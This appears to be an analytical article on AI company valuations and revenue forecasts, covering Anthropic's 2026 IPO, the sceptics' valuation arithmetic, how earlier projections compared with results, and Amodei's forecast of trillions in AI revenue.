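Anthropic would have to grow about 29% a year for ten years to get from its October run rate of $81 billion to $1.04 trillion. That is close to the median rate for companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, but Anthropic would be starting from a level eight times as high. If it issued 2% more shares each year to pay staff or raise money, it would need to reach $1.26 trillion instead, because each share would be a smaller part of the company.

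PitchBook did a similar calculation in June 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. It assumed that investors want a 12% annual return and that cash flow grows 3% a year in the long run. On those assumptions, Anthropic would need free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030 to justify that valuation. If free cash flow were 30% to 35% of revenue, revenue would be $345 billion to $450 billion.

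In PitchBook's other scenarios, Anthropic would be worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion with revenue of $400 billion to $500 billion and high margins, but only $180 billion to $290 billion with revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion and low margins. Revenue in the low-margin scenario is about two-fifths of that in the high-margin one, but the valuation is less than a fifth, so estimating revenue from a valuation requires an assumption about profit.

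### The sceptics' calculation and the replies

The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings published the most direct criticism of Anthropic's valuation four days after it filed its accounts. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, calculated that the company would need $519 billion of revenue a year by 2031 to justify its price. Their method has three steps:

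1. Increase the company's value by 10% a year until 2031.
2. Divide the result by 21.3, the ratio of share price to expected earnings for large US technology companies, to find the profit it needs.
3. Divide the profit by a net margin of 23.7%, which is what a 30% operating margin leaves after 21% tax.

A company valued at $2 trillion would be worth $3.22 trillion after five years of 10% annual growth. To support that value, it would need $151 billion of profit and $638 billion of revenue, compared with Bernstein and Cummings's $519 billion of revenue. Their figure matches a starting value of about $1.63 trillion, which is within the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range they give for the offering. The 30% operating margin is also generous, since they put the median for large technology companies at 23.9%. At that median margin, a company starting at $2 trillion would need about $800 billion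 of revenue.

They found that $519 billion would be more than 14 times what Google earned in its fifth year as a public company, after adjusting for inflation, and more than double what Meta earns now. If Anthropic earned only half as much, they expect its value to halve. They also point to Anthropic's spending commitments, which were $795 billion when they wrote and have since passed $900 billion.

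Google was much smaller when it went public, so its first five years are a poor guide for a company of Anthropic's size. One-fourteenth of $519 billion is $37 billion, and Anthropic had already earned more than that in the twelve months before it listed its shares.

Anthropic's own reported aim of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade gives the sceptics a stronger argument. If it earned that in 2030, its revenue would have to grow 2.6-fold in one year to reach $519 billion in 2031. Buyers of the shares must therefore expect the company to do far better than it reportedly plans.

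Spending by existing customers supports a more optimistic view. Armstrong reports from the filing that business customers who were paying Anthropic a year earlier now pay about nine times as much. The highest figure he found for a public software company was less than twice as much. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's measure leaves out individual subscribers and counts only customers that meet its criteria. Armstrong also attributes part of the summer slowdown to Anthropic cutting off customers who broke its rules, who had supplied 5% to 7% of revenue. But he concludes that a trillion-dollar valuation makes sense only if Anthropic can keep building better models than everyone else more or less forever.

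The investment bank Needham recommended buying Anthropic's shares on their first day of trading and set a target of $150 (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). That price would value Anthropic at about $2.7 trillion. By Bernstein and Cummings's method, the company would need about $865 billion of revenue in 2031 to justify that valuation.

A reader who replied to their article thought the risk was even greater than they suggested. The reader argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google could absorb a failed bet on AI because they have many businesses, whereas Anthropic depends entirely on one technology.

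### What the shares cost now

Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq. The company sold them at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

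The price then swung widely. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the opening price, and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the price five days later. *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) and the German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) put the early December price at about $120. The last column shows the result of applying Bernstein and Cummings's method to each price.

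| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of Anthropic | Revenue needed in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offering | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $480 billion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | $640 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion | $470 billion |
| 3 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion | $690 billion |

Between 24 November and 3 December, the implied revenue for 2031 rose by about $220 billion. Investors can't have learned that much about 2031 in nine days. The offering covered only about 5% of the company's value, so fairly few trades can move the price a lot.

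The price is still a rough measure of what people expect when their own money is at risk. OpenAI's latest reported valuation was close to $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's was $2.2 trillion. For investors to earn 10% a year, with the companies valued at five times sales, the two would need about $1.9 trillion of annual revenue by 2036. That is more than twice the upper estimate of what customers would spend on work in the diffusion scenario, so investors either expect AI to become much more capable or are paying too much.

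### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Information, The New York Times, Reuters and CNBC reported most of the AI companies' projections after seeing what the companies told investors. The table's 2026 revenue figures assume that OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion through December and that Anthropic's October pace holds.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
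| OpenAI earns $11.6 billion in 2025 (OpenAI) | Autumn 2024 | It earned $13.1 billion |
| OpenAI earns about $30 billion in 2026 (OpenAI) | Autumn 2025 | On course for about $35 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a run rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026 (OpenAI) | October 2026 | Still about $50 billion in late November |
| Anthropic earns $2.2 billion in 2025, in its base case (Anthropic) | Early 2025 | It earned $4.6 billion |
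| Anthropic reaches a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026 (Anthropic) | October 2025 | $81 billion by the end of October |
| Anthropic earns up to $70 billion in 2028 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Run rate already higher |
| Anthropic earns $35 billion to $44 billion in 2026 (PitchBook) | June 2026 | On course for about $53 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a run rate of about $10 billion by early 2025 (Aschenbrenner) | June 2024 | Reached in June 2025 |
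| The leading AI company earns about $45 billion in 2026 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Anthropic is on course for about $53 billion |
| OpenAI earns $11 billion to $70 billion in 2027, with a median of $41 billion (FutureSearch) | 2025 | Run rate already above the median |
| Google and Anthropic together earn about $130 billion in 2030 (theCUBE Research) | November 2025 | Anthropic alone has a run rate of $81 billion |

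The largest miss was Anthropic's October 2025 forecast, which underestimated the company's revenue 14 months ahead by a factor of at least three, even though Anthropic had full access to its own accounts. Coding agents took off a few weeks after the forecast, and earlier data could not have shown how much customers would spend on them.

OpenAI's early forecasts were also too low, but by much less, and by November 2026 its run rate had fallen short of its internal expectations. A forecaster who raised every company's projections based on what happened in 2025 would have made a poor forecast for OpenAI in 2026.

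OpenAI raised its longer-term projections for the same years. For 2029, it projected $100 billion in autumn 2024 and $125 billion the following spring. For 2030, it projected $174 billion in spring 2025, about $200 billion that autumn and more than $280 billion in February 2026. None of these projections can be checked yet. The 2030 projection rose about 60% in under a year, which suggests that each projection depended heavily on how fast the company was growing at the time.

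### Forecasters outside the companies

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from OpenAI's recent growth. Its run rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in six months, and he thought that if this trend continued, a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by around mid-2026. At that point, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $85 billion, so his forecast was too high for any one company but close for the two together. He suggested that a company could reach $100 billion if a third of Microsoft's office software customers paid $100 a month for AI. AI for office software has sold far more slowly than he imagined, and most of the revenue came from programming instead.

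*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional leading company that automates its own research. The scenario's revenue figure for 2026 was only slightly too low. This accuracy is weak evidence for its better-known predictions of rapid technical progress, because the same revenue could come from useful coding agents that never automate AI research.

*AI 2027* cites an account by the forecasting company FutureSearch of how an AI company could reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027. Yet in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, calls OpenAI's projection of $125 billion for 2029 plausible in theory but highly implausible in practice.

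Schwarz doubted that tens of millions of people would keep paying $20 a month for chatbots when free ones were nearly as good. He also argued that developers could switch between models immediately, which would push down the price of pay-per-use access. He thought only agents could credibly bring in very large revenue, and OpenAI earned almost nothing from them.

He was right about agents, although Anthropic benefited first. He was wrong to dismiss metered access, because agents use so many tokens that usage fees became Anthropic's largest source of revenue. FutureSearch first gave a 90% range of $10 billion to $90 billion for OpenAI's 2027 revenue, then lowered the top to $70 billion. If OpenAI starts growing again, its 2027 revenue could fall between $70 billion and $90 billion, so the original range may prove the better forecast.

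The record also overrepresents companies that succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic's old projections get attention because the companies grew so much, while hardly anyone checks those of AI companies that failed. Inflection, for example, was once a well-funded competitor, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. Including such companies would probably add many forecasts that were too high.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

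A company raising money benefits from a high projection because it supports a higher share price. Once its shares trade publicly, it also has a reason to forecast low, since investors often sell when a company misses its targets. US law gives companies less protection from lawsuits over forecasts they make when going public, so prospectuses rarely contain revenue projections. This helps explain why Anthropic's $200 billion aim became known through the press.

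An exchange in late 2025 shows how a forecaster's interests can affect the number he chooses. The investor Brad Gerstner asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman answered that revenue was "well more" than that and suggested it could reach $100 billion by 2027. SiliconANGLE concluded that he was talking about run rates, and raised its own estimate of OpenAI's 2025 revenue to $15 billion. OpenAI's accounts later showed revenue of $13.07 billion for the year, as Gerstner had said. Altman's answer was correct only for the run rate, which was about $21 billion at the end of the year.

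Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Altman by saying that OpenAI had met or beaten every business plan he had seen. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI at the time.

Other forecasters have interests too. Cahn's firm, Sequoia, has invested in OpenAI, and his warnings are more credible because they could hurt that investment. According to PitchBook, JPMorgan was among the banks in early talks to sell Anthropic's shares. Aschenbrenner started an AI-focused investment fund after he published his essays. Bernstein and Cummings had already argued in several articles that AI is a bubble, so they had a public position to defend. These interests don't make the arithmetic wrong, but they are a good reason to check the assumptions that push each result toward the one its author would prefer.

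### Amodei's forecast of trillions

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei forecast that AI revenue will reach trillions of dollars before 2030, the boldest forecast by the head of an AI company.

He started from Anthropic's own revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. These figures are run rates, about twice the revenue in the company's accounts, but the accounts show similar growth. He also expected AI to soon match a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of copies of a system as capable as the best human experts.

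He argued that even in a slow version of this scenario, revenue would reach trillions of dollars by 2030. He supposed that such systems arrive in 2028, when the industry earns a few hundred billion dollars a year, and that customers take two years to adopt them.

The first part of his forecast now looks cautious, because the industry's revenue was already approaching $200 billion in August 2026. The rest depends on AI being able to replace skilled professionals by 2028 and on employers reorganising their work within two years, so the forecast belongs to the substitution scenario, not the diffusion scenario. It also assumes much faster growth than recent trends suggest. Even on the faster of the two growth paths to 2030, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach only about $1.35 trillion by the end of 2029.

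Amodei was much more careful when Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy more computing capacity if he believed this. A company has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, he said, it would be $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could commit to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. But nothing could then save the company from bankruptcy if revenue came to only $800 billion, or if the growth came just a year late.

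The first number may be right, since Anthropic is on course for a run rate of about $100 billion. The second would require another tenfold increase, and the recent slowdown gives no reason to expect one.

Anthropic's purchase commitments reflect the caution more than the forecast. Its commitments for October 2027 to December 2030 would support about $202 billion of revenue a year. If the industry earned $2 trillion a year and Anthropic kept its present share of about a third, it would earn more than three times that. The commitments don't prove that Amodei doubts his forecast, because even a confident chief executive would order less computing than he expects to need. A company that orders too little loses sales to its rivals, but one that orders too much can go bankrupt.
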